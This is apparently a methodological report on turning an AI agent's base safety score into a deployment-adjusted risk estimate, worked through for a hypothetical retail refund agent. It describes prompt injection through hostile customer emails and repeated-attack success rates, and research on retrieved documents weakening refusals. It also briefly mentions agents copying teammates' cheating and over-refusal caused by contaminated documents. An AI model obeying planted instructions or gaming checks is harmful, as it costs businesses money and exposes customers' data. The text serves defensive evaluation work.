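| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 3.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 2.3 |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 0.93 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 0.64 |

The ratios for Llama and Claude are rough because their starting rates are so low. Gemma's apparent improvement is misleading. It also refused 22% of harmless questions when given documents, so it seems to have been bad at using the documents rather than cautious.

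An and colleagues found two ways that harmless text led to harmful answers. Sometimes the model repurposed the information, for example by using a passage on how police track cars to give advice on avoiding pursuit. At other times it added dangerous details from its own training, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without accompanying documents, carries over poorly to summarizing sources.

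Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, found that retrieval made the same model more accurate but less safe. With access to Wikipedia, Llama 3.2's answers to factual questions improved from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5, while its refusals on one test of harmful requests fell from 82% to 65%. Adding safety instructions raised refusals to 75%. All five models in the study, most of them small, refused less often with retrieval on both harmfulness tests. Retrieval from the open web was not consistently worse than retrieval from Wikipedia. But fewer refusals don't always mean harmful answers, and on the test where Llama's refusals fell to 65%, its safety score fell only from 4.71 to 4.29 out of 5.

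Two studies from 2026 tried to find out which property of the documents causes this. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, gave eight open models a fixed web page with each harmful request. Harmful compliance rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% with one, an odds ratio of 2.2. Even pages that warned against the behavior raised the average harmfulness of responses from 1.80 to 2.25 on a scale of 1 to 5, while off-topic pages left it about the same. For example, a guide to emergency evacuation led one model to write a bomb threat it had refused to write without the page. Warning pages raised the score by less than 0.1 points on GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.61 on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

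Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, only partly confirmed this. They gave five open models 346 harmful questions with no documents, a document containing the answer, on-topic documents without the answer, or random documents. Documents containing the answer made every model less safe. On-topic documents without the answer clearly did so only for Qwen 2.5, while Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe answers no more often than they did without documents. The two studies used different models, instructions and judges, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement. For now, whether harmless documents are enough to change a model's behavior seems to depend on the model and setup, so a company has to test its own.

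In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test, the models were safest when given random documents, partly because they replied that the documents didn't contain the answer. This kind of refusal lasts only until someone adds the missing document. If the retailer mistakenly puts its accurate, well-maintained staff guide to common refund frauds in the same collection as its help pages, a customer who asks how to get a refund without returning the item may receive an answer that helps them do it.

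### Hostile text

None of these experiments on harmful requests involved an attacker who planted instructions in the documents. That risk, prompt injection, depends mainly on who can write to the source:

| Source | Who can write to it | How bad text reaches the agent | How far the damage spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help pages | Staff | Somebody changes a page and the search picks it | Every customer whose question brings up the page |
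| Customer emails | Anyone | The sender puts it directly in front of the agent | One case at a time, but the sender can try again |
| Open web | Anyone | A search engine has to return the page | Every user who gets the page, until its owner removes it |

Ask Practical Law AI is close to the first row, since it draws only on material that Thomson Reuters's attorney editors create and curate. A closed collection has few hostile documents, but even one can do a lot of damage. If it turns up in 3% of the retailer's 100,000 annual requests, it exposes 3,000 of them. A help center that includes customer reviews isn't really closed, since outsiders write part of it.

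The original chat test contained no emails, so the retrieval modifier has to be an added term. It equals the share of cases that contain hostile text multiplied by the share of those cases in which the agent obeys that text. Attackers reuse emails that work, so an estimate from a month with few attacks may be far too low.

Contaminated documents can also make models refuse harmless requests, as *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes. If an abusive sentence in an email makes the agent reject a valid refund, an unsafe rate that counts only harmful actions won't include that error.

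### Three modifiers for the refund agent

In the retailer's original test, the assistant promised a forbidden refund in 3% of cases and revealed another customer's order in 1%. Suppose that help pages reduce forbidden refund promises as much as search reduced Opus 4.5's average, and that retrieved text increases privacy failures as much as web pages did across Nawal and colleagues' models. Suppose also that 0.5% of requests include an email with hostile instructions, and that the agent obeys one in five of these emails.

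| Failure | Before | Modifier | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a forbidden refund | 3% | Odds × 0.29 | 0.9% |
| Reveals another customer's order | 1% | Odds × 2.2 | 2.2% |
| Pays a refund because of a manipulated email | 0% | Add 0.5% × 20% | 0.1% |
| Total | 4% | | 3.2% |

Using a single retrieval modifier of 0.8 would make this look like an improvement, although privacy failures have more than doubled and the agent now pays about 100 manipulated refunds a year. Payment permissions could limit those losses but would not protect the customers whose orders the agent reveals.

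The borrowed odds ratios come from different models and tasks, so the retailer should replace them with its own. It could run the same cases with no documents, with the current help pages, with an outdated page and with the relevant page missing, and count false promises and disclosures separately. It should test emails separately by sending hostile messages to a copy of the system that can't pay anyone. If the retailer later lets the agent read product reviews or search the web, it should repeat these tests even if the model hasn't changed.

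## Combining the adjustments into one score

The retailer now has separate adjustments for tools, retrieval, autonomy and human review. Combining them takes five steps:

1. Fix the failure and the unit. The rate can count bad responses, bad actions or bad cases (a case being one customer's request from start to finish), but every later number has to count the same thing.
2. Apply the conditions that change what the agent tries to do, such as tools and retrieval, by multiplying the odds.
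3. Account for the number of actions in a case.
4. Apply human review, which removes a share of the failures.
5. Report severity next to the rate, without multiplying the two.

The adjustment for review comes after those for tools and retrieval because staff check what the agent proposes when it already has both. The order hardly matters at low failure rates. If tools and retrieval triple the odds of failure and staff miss half the failures, a base score of 4% becomes 5.6% with review last and 5.8% with review first. A base score of 40% becomes 33% and 43%, respectively.

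Nuclear risk analysts use a similar order. Whaley and colleagues describe SPAR-H, in which the analyst adjusts the error probability for working conditions, then for dependence between errors, and finally applies a suggested floor of 1 in 100,000. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, which also leaves credit for recovering from an error until the end.

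### The refund agent, from 4% to 5.6%

Suppose each case contains one action that could go wrong, and the retailer has chosen a central value and a range for each adjustment. All the values are invented.

| | Central | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base score | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Tools multiply the odds by | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Retrieval multiplies the odds by | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Cases in which the agent proposes a bad action | 11.1% | 4% | 25% |
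| Share of bad actions that staff miss | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Cases in which a bad action takes effect | 5.6% | 1.2% | 22.5% |

In the central column, tools and retrieval together triple the odds, which gives 11.1%. Staff miss half of those failures, leaving 5.6%.

Multiplying the two odds ratios assumes that tools have the same proportional effect with or without retrieval. Most methods for estimating human error also multiply their factors. Baweja and colleagues interviewed eight developers and researchers of these methods, who generally described multiplication as a historical convention and offered no strong mathematical reason for it. The few studies that tested factors together, such as heat and noise, mostly found that their effects add.

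IDHEAS-ECA starts at 1 and adds the amount by which each modifier exceeds 1, so 2 and 1.5 combine to 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, instead of the 3 that multiplying gives. Applying 2.5 to the retailer's odds gives a rate before review of 9.4% instead of 11.1%. In the highest column, 4 and 2 combine to 5 instead of 8, and the rate before review is 17% instead of 25%. We can't tell from studies of people in hot, noisy rooms which rule suits a language model, but the choice changes the result substantially, and many teams would make it without noticing.

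Adding the adjustments can also produce an invalid probability. IDHEAS-ECA applies its sum to a probability rather than to odds. When Baweja and colleagues simulated it, between about 1% and nearly 50% of scenarios gave a probability above 1, depending on the type of failure.

Some conditions apply only part of the time. An older method called HEART shrinks a multiplier *m* to 1 + (*m* − 1) × *s*, where *s* is the extent to which the condition applies. If the agent needs its tools in only 30% of cases, the factor of 2 becomes 1.3 and the 4% becomes 5.1%. Calculating the two groups of cases separately and averaging them also gives 5.1%, so the shortcut works well here.

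### How wide the range should be

The range from 1.2% to 22.5% comes from setting every input to its best value, then every input to its worst. If the errors in the three estimates are unrelated, the estimates are unlikely to all be at their best or all at their worst. A simulation allows for this by drawing a random value for each input, calculating the result and repeating this thousands of times.

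With three possible values per input, the retailer can list all 27 combinations instead. Suppose each input has a 50% chance of its central value and a 25% chance of each extreme. There is then a 1 in 64 chance that all three take their worst values. About 91% of the probability lies between 2.0% and 12.9%, a range about half as wide as the original.

That narrower range holds only if the errors are unrelated. If the retailer set all three adjustments with the same tidy test emails, messier emails from real customers could make the agent worse with tools, worse with documents and harder to check, all at once. A one-in-five chance that the three inputs move together in this way raises the probabilities of the worst and best results from 1.6% to 6.3% each. The 90% range then widens back to 1.2% to 22.5%. Simulation software that draws each input separately will leave this out unless the analyst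 builds in the link.

The base score is also uncertain. Using its confidence interval of 3% to 5.4% instead of 4% lowers the minimum to 0.9% and raises the maximum to 28%.

Changing one input at a time shows where more testing would help most:

| Input varied, others central | Final rate |
|---|---|
| Tools | 2.9% to 10.0% |
| Human review | 3.3% to 10.0% |
| Retrieval | 3.8% to 7.1% |

The effect of human review is probably the easiest to measure. If the retailer plants 100 bad requests and staff miss 50, the 95% confidence interval for the share missed is about 40% to 60%. That alone narrows the overall range from 1.2–22.5% to 1.6–15%.

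### Ten actions in a case

Suppose each case takes ten actions, staff check every action, and 5.6% of actions are still bad after the check. If the failures are independent, 1 − 0.944¹⁰, or about 44%, of cases contain at least one bad action. If the failures instead cluster so that every action in an affected case is bad, only 5.6% of cases are affected.

The timing of review also changes the calculation. If staff look only once, at the end of the case, the calculation has to combine the ten actions before applying the rate at which staff miss bad cases. With independent failures, 69% of cases contain a bad proposal. If staff miss half of those, 35% of all cases go through with a bad proposal.

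How much failures cluster depends on what causes them. Whaley and colleagues trace dependence between operators' errors to "mindset", where a crew that has misunderstood the situation keeps making mistakes until new information corrects the misunderstanding. Similarly, an agent that has confused two customers could get all ten actions wrong, whereas occasional slips in copying an amount would be spread across many cases.

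The independent formula can badly overestimate the risk from repeated attacks. According to VentureBeat, a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a graphical interface without safeguards, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight. Presumably some attack scenarios fail nearly every time, even when repeated.

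### When one condition changes the effect of another

A tool that can make payments adds more risk when the agent reads hostile text. An email that tricks the agent produces a bad reply if the agent can only look up orders, but it can cost money if the agent can also pay refunds. The effect of hostile text also depends on the type of tool. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but succeeded 17.8% of the time on the graphical interface. No single modifier for "reads untrusted text" fits both results. The graphical interface test also used extended thinking, so the figures can't show how much of the difference came from the interface.

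Suppose the retailer tests its agent without review in four configurations, with 1,000 separate cases in each:

| | No retrieval | Retrieval, including emails |
|---|---|---|
| No payment tool | 40 unsafe (4.0%) | 59 unsafe (5.9%) |
| Payment tool | 77 unsafe (7.7%) | 200 unsafe (20.0%) |

Separately, the tool doubles the odds and retrieval multiplies them by 1.5. Together they should give 11.1%, but the measured rate is 20%. An interaction term *g* accounts for the difference:

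adjusted odds = base odds × 2 × 1.5 × *g*

*g* = (odds with both × odds with neither) / (odds with tool only × odds with retrieval only)

Here *g* is about 2 and applies only when both conditions are present. It raises the final rate after review from 5.6% to 10%. Even with 4,000 cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.3, because the estimate combines the sampling errors of four rates.

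The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. If the tool and retrieval added their percentage points, the rate with both would be 9.6%, which is no interaction in points but a *g* of 0.85 in odds. A published interaction is of little use to others without its scale. A failure that needs both the tool and retrieval, such as a payment triggered by a hostile email, has a rate of zero in three of the four cells, so it needs an added term instead of *g*.

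The effect of human review depends on the other conditions because reviewers are more likely to miss failures that look plausible. Suppose half of the agent's bad proposals are obvious, such as a refund larger than the order, and staff miss 20% of them. The other half look reasonable, and staff miss 80% of those. Overall, staff miss 50%, as in the worked example. If retrieval lets the agent quote a help page in support of its mistakes, and three-quarters of them look reasonable as a result, staff miss 65%, which raises the final rate from 5.6% to 7.2%.

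This also limits what the retailer gains from a better model. If an upgrade removes all the obvious failures, bad proposals fall by half, from 11.1% to 5.6%. Staff miss 80% of those that remain, so the rate after review falls only from 5.6% to 4.4%. Similarly, Anthropic's human testers caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands that the automatic classifier missed than of those it caught.

### How many combinations to test

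A *full factorial* test runs every combination of the conditions. Four yes-or-no conditions (a payment tool, retrieval, working through a case without pausing, and human review) give 2⁴ = 16 configurations. At 1,000 cases per configuration, the retailer needs 16,000 runs. It can then estimate the effect of each condition, all six interactions between pairs, and the rarer interactions among three or four. Adding a second model doubles the number of configurations, but is worthwhile because the same scaffold had opposite effects on two models' sycophancy.

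Gringras used this design to cross models, scaffolds and benchmarks. The scaffold alone explained 0.5% of the variation in safety, while its interaction with the benchmark explained 1.5%. The map-reduce scaffold lowered scores by about 19 points on common misconceptions but raised them by about 7 on judging which requests to refuse, so testing on only one of those benchmarks would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

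A *fractional factorial* test runs a chosen subset of the possible configurations. JMP's *Fractional Factorial Designs* gives an industrial example with gas flow, temperature and two power settings, where eight runs replace 16. For the retailer, the eight runs could be the configurations with an even number of conditions switched on: none, each of the six pairs, and all four.

The saving comes at the cost of telling some interactions apart. In this half-size design, they are visible only in these combinations:

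- payment tool with retrieval, mixed with autonomy with review
- payment tool with autonomy, mixed with retrieval with review
- payment tool with review, mixed with retrieval with autonomy

Suppose the test shows a large extra risk for the first combination. Hostile emails may be reaching the payment tool, or staff may be checking less carefully because the agent works more independently. The retailer would restrict the emails in the first case and change how staff work in the second, but it can't tell from the eight runs which fix it needs. Interactions among three conditions can also distort the estimated effects of single conditions, although JMP describes those effects as free of confounding with any interaction. That description is strictly true only for interactions between two conditions.

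A fraction is a reasonable way to find out which conditions matter, but here the first combination joins two interactions that we have good reason to expect. It may be better to use eight runs to test every combination of three conditions. One of the developers interviewed by Baweja and colleagues suggested something similar for human error. The retailer could test every combination of the payment tool, retrieval and autonomy, and save all the agent's proposals. Staff could then review the saved proposals to get results for the other eight configurations without running the agent again. This wouldn't work if the agent reacts to a rejection by trying another route, so the retailer would still need some live tests.

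### One number or a profile

The 5.6% combines two kinds of failure, forbidden refunds and disclosures of another customer's order. Suppose tools and retrieval triple the odds of each, and staff who concentrate on the amount being paid miss 40% of the bad refunds and 75% of the disclosures:

| Failure | Chat test | Agent proposes | Takes effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden refund | 3% | 8.5% | 3.4% | Money the retailer may recover |
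| Another customer's order revealed | 1% | 2.9% | 2.2% | Nobody can undo it |
| Total | 4% | 11.4% | 5.6% | |

(Tripling the odds of each type separately gives a total of 11.4% instead of 11.1%, because odds don't add up the way rates do.) Disclosures now make up about two-fifths of the failures, up from a quarter. A reader who saw only the 5.6% would not know that review does little to reduce disclosures, the worse problem.

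Averages across benchmarks can hide even more, because gains on some cancel losses on others. The critic that barely changed Gringras's pooled safety score lowered scores by 7.6 points on social bias and raised them by 4.1 on common misconceptions. New models can be similarly uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. But in tests of agents without the usual production safeguards, it had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of any model evaluated. The prompt injection results matter more to a company whose agent reads strangers' emails, and the refusal rate matters more to one that lets strangers give the agent instructions.

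Gringras also estimated how well a model's overall score would hold up with different benchmarks and scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfectly reliable. The estimate was 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. It rested on only five models, so it doesn't prove that a combined score is useless, but nobody could safely rely on one. Tripling the benchmarks to 12 and doubling the scaffolds to eight would raise the estimate only to about 0.5. Gringras's proposed scorecard therefore lists safety rates by benchmark and configuration, with no overall index.

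A single number still has advantages. A company comparing 20 agents needs a way to rank them, and a company with a long list of results can draw attention to the flattering ones. Profiles also divide the data, which makes each result less certain. The 1% disclosure rate is based on ten failures in 1,000 cases, so its confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If 12 independent failure types are each tested at the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 46% chance that at least one will appear to have changed when none has.

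The total in the table is easier to defend than an average across benchmarks because, assuming no case contains both failures, it is the share of cases in which something went wrong. The retailer should report it below the two rows it comes from, with a range for each, since a reader can't work out the rows from the total alone.

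## Testing whether adjusted scores can be trusted

The retailer's 5.6% came from invented adjustments. Measured ones could be wrong too, and checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the error. The retailer can test them in three ways. It can have several people score the same deployment separately, to see whether the result depends on the scorer. It can use a modifier to predict the result for a model or deployment that wasn't used to set the modifier (a *held-out test*). And it can compare adjusted scores with the harm that later occurs. Agreement between assessors is the easiest to test but proves the least, since they may all make the same mistake. If they disagree widely, though, at least some of them must be wrong.

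### Whether assessors agree

Wunder and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to each rate four flaws from short written descriptions. The analysis focused on three inputs: attack vector, user interaction and scope (whether the damage can cross into another security authority).

| Flaw | Input | Most common answer | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious document opened in Adobe Acrobat | Attack vector | Local | about 60% |
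| Malicious download in Google Chrome | Attack vector | Network | about 70% |
| Malicious link to a website | User interaction | Required | 76% |
| Malicious code stored on a web page | User interaction | Required | 58% |
| Each of five flaws | Scope | Unchanged | about 60% |

When people split 58 to 42 on a yes-or-no question, two of them picked at random agree 51% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses match. The question about stored code is hard because the victim only has to visit the page. FIRST's published examples count the visit as user interaction, but many participants didn't. For the 9.8 flaw in the earlier CVSS example, changing that answer moves the score by a full point.

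Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, with 27 going up and 24 going down, so the participants were inconsistent rather than generally stricter or more lenient than before.

Years of experience with CVSS made no detectable difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the official documents while scoring scored more accurately. About 30% of participants had never read those documents. All the personal factors that Wunder and colleagues examined explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy, which suggests that the problem lies more in CVSS than in its users.

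The survey may overstate how much finished scores vary, because participants worked alone. At work, 55% of them have coworkers who always or often review their scores. But the survey may understate how much deployment modifiers would vary, because these depend on context by definition, and the researchers deliberately chose inputs that depend little on it. Participants complained 67 times that they lacked the context to rate the damage inputs, but only three to nine times for each of the three inputs in the table. An assessor who knows the system would at least have the information these participants lacked.

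OWASP's evidence for AIVSS doesn't show how often two assessors would agree. They could easily disagree about how well an agent's risks are mitigated. The refund agent that scored 8.9 without mitigation scores 7.4 with "partial" mitigation and 5.9 with "strong". If half of all assessors called its controls partial and half called them strong, two assessors would put the same agent in different severity bands half the time. A company could measure agreement with little effort by having ten people separately score one agent from the same file and record every input. It would also learn which inputs cause the disagreement.

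### Nuclear analysts' predictions against real crews

Nuclear researchers in human reliability analysis (HRA), the field SPAR-H comes from, have tested agreement and prediction together. In *The International HRA Empirical Study* (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2014), 13 teams of analysts predicted how likely crews were to fail at specified tasks. Fourteen crews attempted the tasks in a full-scale reactor simulator in Norway. The people reviewing the predictions didn't see the crews' results until they had finished their review.

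The tasks came in simple and complicated versions. In one scenario, a tube breaks inside a steam generator, and the crew has to identify that generator and isolate it. All 14 crews managed this in the simple version, but seven did not when some of the radiation readings also failed.

The predictions for a single task typically varied by a factor of about 10 in one family of scenarios and about 100 in the other, even after the researchers excluded the highest and lowest. A tenfold spread centered on the retailer's 5.6% would run from 1.8% to 18%.

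Many teams were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. One team gave a 2.5% chance of failure to a task that every crew failed. It had assumed that crews would diagnose the problem correctly once they were following the emergency procedures, so it counted only slips in carrying out the steps. Other teams spotted many of the conditions that hurt the crews' performance but didn't raise their estimates of failure to match. Someone filling in a form about an AI system can likewise record correctly that an agent reads hostile emails and still apply a modifier that is far too small.

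None of the methods gave estimates that were consistently too high or too low. Regulators often assume that some method is cautious by nature and use it for screening, so the NRC advises them to keep this finding in mind.

The study also tested the dependence rules that SPAR-H shares with THERP, which raise the chance of a second error after a first. In one scenario, seven of ten crews failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry. Most teams judged such crews likely to fail again, and one put the chance at 31%. All seven then succeeded in time to prevent damage to the reactor core. If the 31% estimate were right, all seven would succeed about 7% of the time, so this is only moderate evidence against that estimate, but many of the other teams erred in the same direction. The researchers suggest that new information and changing conditions can help a crew recover from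 its first mistake. A rule based only on whether the same people are using the same procedure doesn't account for this.

The study could hardly test the predictions for the easy tasks. If none of 14 crews fails, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 13%, with 90% confidence. The researchers therefore gave more weight to whether the predictions ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty. Taken together, the predictions mostly ranked them correctly, though individual teams often got the order wrong.

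The international study couldn't separate disagreement between methods from disagreement between people, because almost every method was used by only one team. A follow-up at a US plant assigned two teams to each of four methods. In *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014) report that for most tasks, the estimates of the two teams using a method differed by a factor of about 10 or less. SPAR-H's estimates were less consistent than those of the other three methods. The inconsistency came mainly from choices the instructions left to analysts, such as how to rate a condition or whether to give credit for correcting an error.

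These teams had better information than most assessors get, since they had visited the plant, watched a crew train and interviewed the trainers. Most methods ranked the tasks correctly, with a few exceptions, but many teams underestimated the hardest task, which all four crews failed. Studying the task in more detail didn't always produce a better estimate. The full report, *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), found significant agreement between the two studies' conclusions.

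AI testers can run a model thousands of times, so they can set their modifiers on far more data than nuclear researchers, who had to book licensed crews for every trial. But the modifiers still depend on the analysts' choices, and a modifier set on some models may not work on another.

### Predicting the model that was left out

Suppose a company knew how much the map-reduce scaffold had changed the scores of five of Gringras's six models and wanted to predict the change for the sixth. The simplest modifier is the average change among the other five. Gringras didn't run this test, but the published changes are enough to calculate it. All figures are in percentage points of the overall safety score:

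| Model left out | Actual change | Prediction from the other five | Miss | Miss if predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | −5.4 | 9.7 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | −7.0 | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 | +0.9 | −8.6 | 9.5 | 0.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | −7.2 | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | −5.3 | 10.2 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | −8.5 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Average | | | 6.7 | 7.6 |

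On average, using the modifier is less than a point more accurate than ignoring the scaffold. It is almost exactly right for GPT-5.2 and Mistral but off by nine or ten points for the other four models, so a company that tested it only on GPT-5.2 would have thought it was accurate.

Gemini's figure covers three benchmarks instead of four because Gringras had no usable sycophancy results for it. The modifier looks better without Gemini, with an average miss of 6.8 points against 8.9 for predicting no change. Using odds ratios instead of points, with all six models, gives an average miss of 6.6. The choice of scale makes little difference here, and the misses remain because the models respond differently to the scaffold.

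If the company tested directly, running about 30 randomly chosen cases through the new model and the scaffold, sampling error would put its estimate off by about 6.7 points on average, the same as the modifier. With 100 cases, the average error would be about 3.5 points. The modifier also needs an accurate base score for the new model, which takes its own testing. For common failures, then, it's hard to see why anyone who can run the deployed system even briefly would rely on a modifier borrowed from other models.

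If a failure happens in 1% of cases, a test of 30 cases has a 74% chance of missing it. For failures this rare, a modifier might be more informative than a small test, but somebody would have to check that on such failures, and Gringras's overall scores mostly concern common ones.

### The generalizability coefficient

Gringras's low reliability estimate for overall safety scores answers a different question from the held-out test. It concerns whether the differences between models would survive a change of benchmarks and scaffolds. The *generalizability coefficient* is

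*G* = *V* / (*V* + *E*)

where *V* is the variance between models in the scores they would average over all the benchmarks and scaffolds that testers might have used. *E* is the extra variance that comes from having used only a few of them:

*E* = *b*/*n* + *s*/*m* + *r*/(*nm*)

Here *n* is the number of benchmarks and *m* is the number of scaffolds (counting direct use as one). The term *b* measures how much the differences between models change from benchmark to benchmark, *s* measures the same for scaffolds, and *r* is the remaining variation. *G* is roughly the expected correlation between the results of two laboratories that score the same models but each pick their own benchmarks and scaffolds. A *G* of 1 means they would agree perfectly, and a *G* of 0 means one laboratory's scores would not help predict the other's.

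Gringras estimated 0.251 from five models, four benchmarks and four configurations. *V* was about 0.00069, so lasting differences between models had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The estimate implies an *E* of about 0.0021, or a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. A model that leads by four points on such a test may therefore lead because of which tests were chosen. Most of the instability comes from the benchmarks, so adding benchmarks would reduce it more than adding scaffolds.

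Gringras calculated the 95% interval, 0 to 0.879, by drawing five models from the original five, with repeats allowed, 10,000 times. Other reasonable analysis choices also change the estimate a lot. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini, and 0 on the data before exclusions.

These results don't show whether overall scores are useless or quite good for comparing models, so nobody can cite the results to justify basing a deployment decision on a single score.

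*G* also doesn't measure whether modifiers are accurate. If all the models were equally safe on average and map-reduce lowered each one's score by exactly seven points, the modifier would be perfect but *G* would be zero. *G* could also be close to 1 while every modifier was off by ten points, if the models differed enormously in safety.

*G* is also not quite the right measure for a company that wants to know whether a model is safe enough, rather than safer than a rival. That company has to consider how hard the chosen benchmarks are, which *G* leaves out because difficulty affects all models alike. In Gringras's data, the benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results and the model only 1.5%. Generalizability theory has a stricter coefficient that includes benchmark difficulty and can't be higher than *G*.

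### Narrower modifiers

The held-out test above was hard on modifiers because it mixed four kinds of failure and models from six companies. A modifier for one kind of failure in one family of models ought to do better. Gringras's figures allow the same leave-one-out calculation for single benchmarks:

| What changed | Benchmark | Average miss with the modifier | Average miss if predicting no change |
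|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive instructions to check for bias | Social bias | 7.3 | 9.7 |
| Aggressive instructions to check for misconceptions | Common misconceptions | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Map-reduce | Sycophancy (five models) | 11.0 | 8.9 |

The modifier for bias instructions cuts the average error by about a quarter. All six models scored 2 to 22 points worse on the bias test with those instructions, so an average captures part of the effect. The misconception instructions raised every model's score. Map-reduce made some models more sycophantic and others less, and using the modifier there gives larger errors than using none. A modifier for a single type of failure therefore helps only if the condition pushes most models in the same direction, which a company can't know until it has tested several.

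Models from one company share much of their training, so they may respond more alike. Gringras tested only one model from each company, so the results can't show whether they do. In the experiments on agents that copy their teammates' cheating, Claude Opus 4.7 was less resistant than Claude Opus 5.5, which gives some reason for doubt. The setups differed, so this doesn't prove that modifiers fail within a family, but it suggests testing the modifiers again after each new version.

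A modifier could also be based on what causes the score to change instead of on the model's name. Across five models, those that more often repeated the user's opinions when splitting up a question also tended to become more sycophantic under map-reduce, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This pattern might predict a sixth model's change much better than an average would, but it is exploratory and comes from only five models. Testers would also have to run a new model through the scaffold to find out how often it repeats the user's opinions, and by then they could score its answers directly.

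The best candidates for reuse across models are probably modifiers that don't depend on the model's behavior. The retailer's warehouse rule, for example, should block forged claims whichever model sends the request. The retailer can test that rule with a few hundred forged requests and reuse the result after a model upgrade, unless the new model gets around the rule. Modifiers for tool access and retrieval describe how a particular model reacts, so their results can't be reused in the same way.

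To test a narrow modifier fairly, the retailer should write down the modifier's prediction for the next model version before running any tests on that version. It should then compare the prediction's error with the error from assuming no change and the error from a direct test of a size the retailer could realistically run. The modifier is worth keeping only if its error is smaller than both.

### Comparing scores with harm in use

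A modifier that predicts test results well may still predict harm poorly if customers behave differently from the test cases. To check this, a company needs to count both the incidents and the opportunities for them, or *exposure*. Suppose one agent has caused 10 incidents in a million actions and another has caused 4 in 50,000. The second agent's incident rate is eight times the first's, even though it has caused fewer incidents. CORTEX's likelihood ratings don't account for this difference.

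For common failures, the retailer can audit a random sample of finished cases. If it checks 500 cases and finds 28 bad actions, the estimated rate is 5.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.9% to 8.0%. That would support the central estimate and rule out most of the earlier range of 1.2% to 22.5%. The retailer can't rely on complaints, because a customer who gets an undeserved refund has no reason to report it.

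Serious failures are usually too rare to test adjusted scores by comparing incident rates. Showing that one setup has twice the incident rate of another takes about 70 incidents in total, assuming equal exposure, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A retailer should not wait for 70 serious leaks of customer data before deciding whether its modifier works.

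*Near misses*, in which a safeguard stops a bad action, are more common and do no harm. But a log of near misses leaves out the bad actions that the safeguard missed. In the worked example, the agent makes about 11,100 bad proposals in 100,000 requests. Staff who catch half of them record 5,550 near misses and let 5,550 bad actions through. If the staff become careless and catch only a fifth, they record 2,220 near misses and let 8,880 bad actions through. Anyone watching only the near-miss count would think the agent had become much safer. The retailer can measure the catch rate separately by planting known bad requests, which shows whether the agent has improved or the reviewers have become worse. Logs can also be incomplete, as were the transcripts that Anthropic first searched for unauthorized access.

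If a company adds controls because of a high score and no incident follows, the score looks like a false alarm, even though the controls may have prevented an incident. The company should therefore rescore the agent whenever the agent's controls change, and compare incidents with the score that applied at the time.

Adjusted scores also have to predict incidents better than base scores do. If the base scores already rank a company's 20 deployments in the right order, the modifiers add work without improving the ranking. AIVSS, CORTEX, AURA and TrustX ARC don't include this comparison in the evidence they offer for their scores.

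Anthropic's audit of flagged Claude Code sessions comes closer to a real test, because it compared the rates of harmful actions under manual approval and auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the ratio between the two rates can't serve as a modifier. Anthropic could test how human approval affects the rate of harmful actions by randomly assigning willing users to a mode and auditing a random sample of their sessions.

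## Using an adjusted score to approve or refuse a deployment

The retailer has to decide whether to launch its refund agent before it has any incidents to check the 5.6% estimate against. Suppose it sets two limits in advance. It will accept forbidden refunds in up to 5% of cases, because it can recover some of the money, but disclosures of another customer's order in only 0.1%. The central estimates were 3.4% for refunds and 2.2% for disclosures, so the agent meets the refund limit, but its disclosure rate is 22 times the limit. If the retailer had set only a single limit of 6% on the total, it would have approved the agent.

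Even the pass on refunds depends on which estimate the retailer uses. If tools multiply the odds by four (the top of the estimated range) instead of two, the rate of forbidden refunds after review is 6.3%. The retailer should choose its rule for such cases before it knows which rule gives the answer it wants.

### Rules for giving credit

When nobody has measured a condition, the safest rule is to use its worst plausible value, as CVSS 4.0 does for blank security requirements and AIVSS does for unproven mitigations. The retailer would then use the factor of four for tools and refuse the launch until it had better evidence. The rule's weakness is that the team decides which values are plausible, and a team that sets its range at one to two will never calculate the 6.3% figure.

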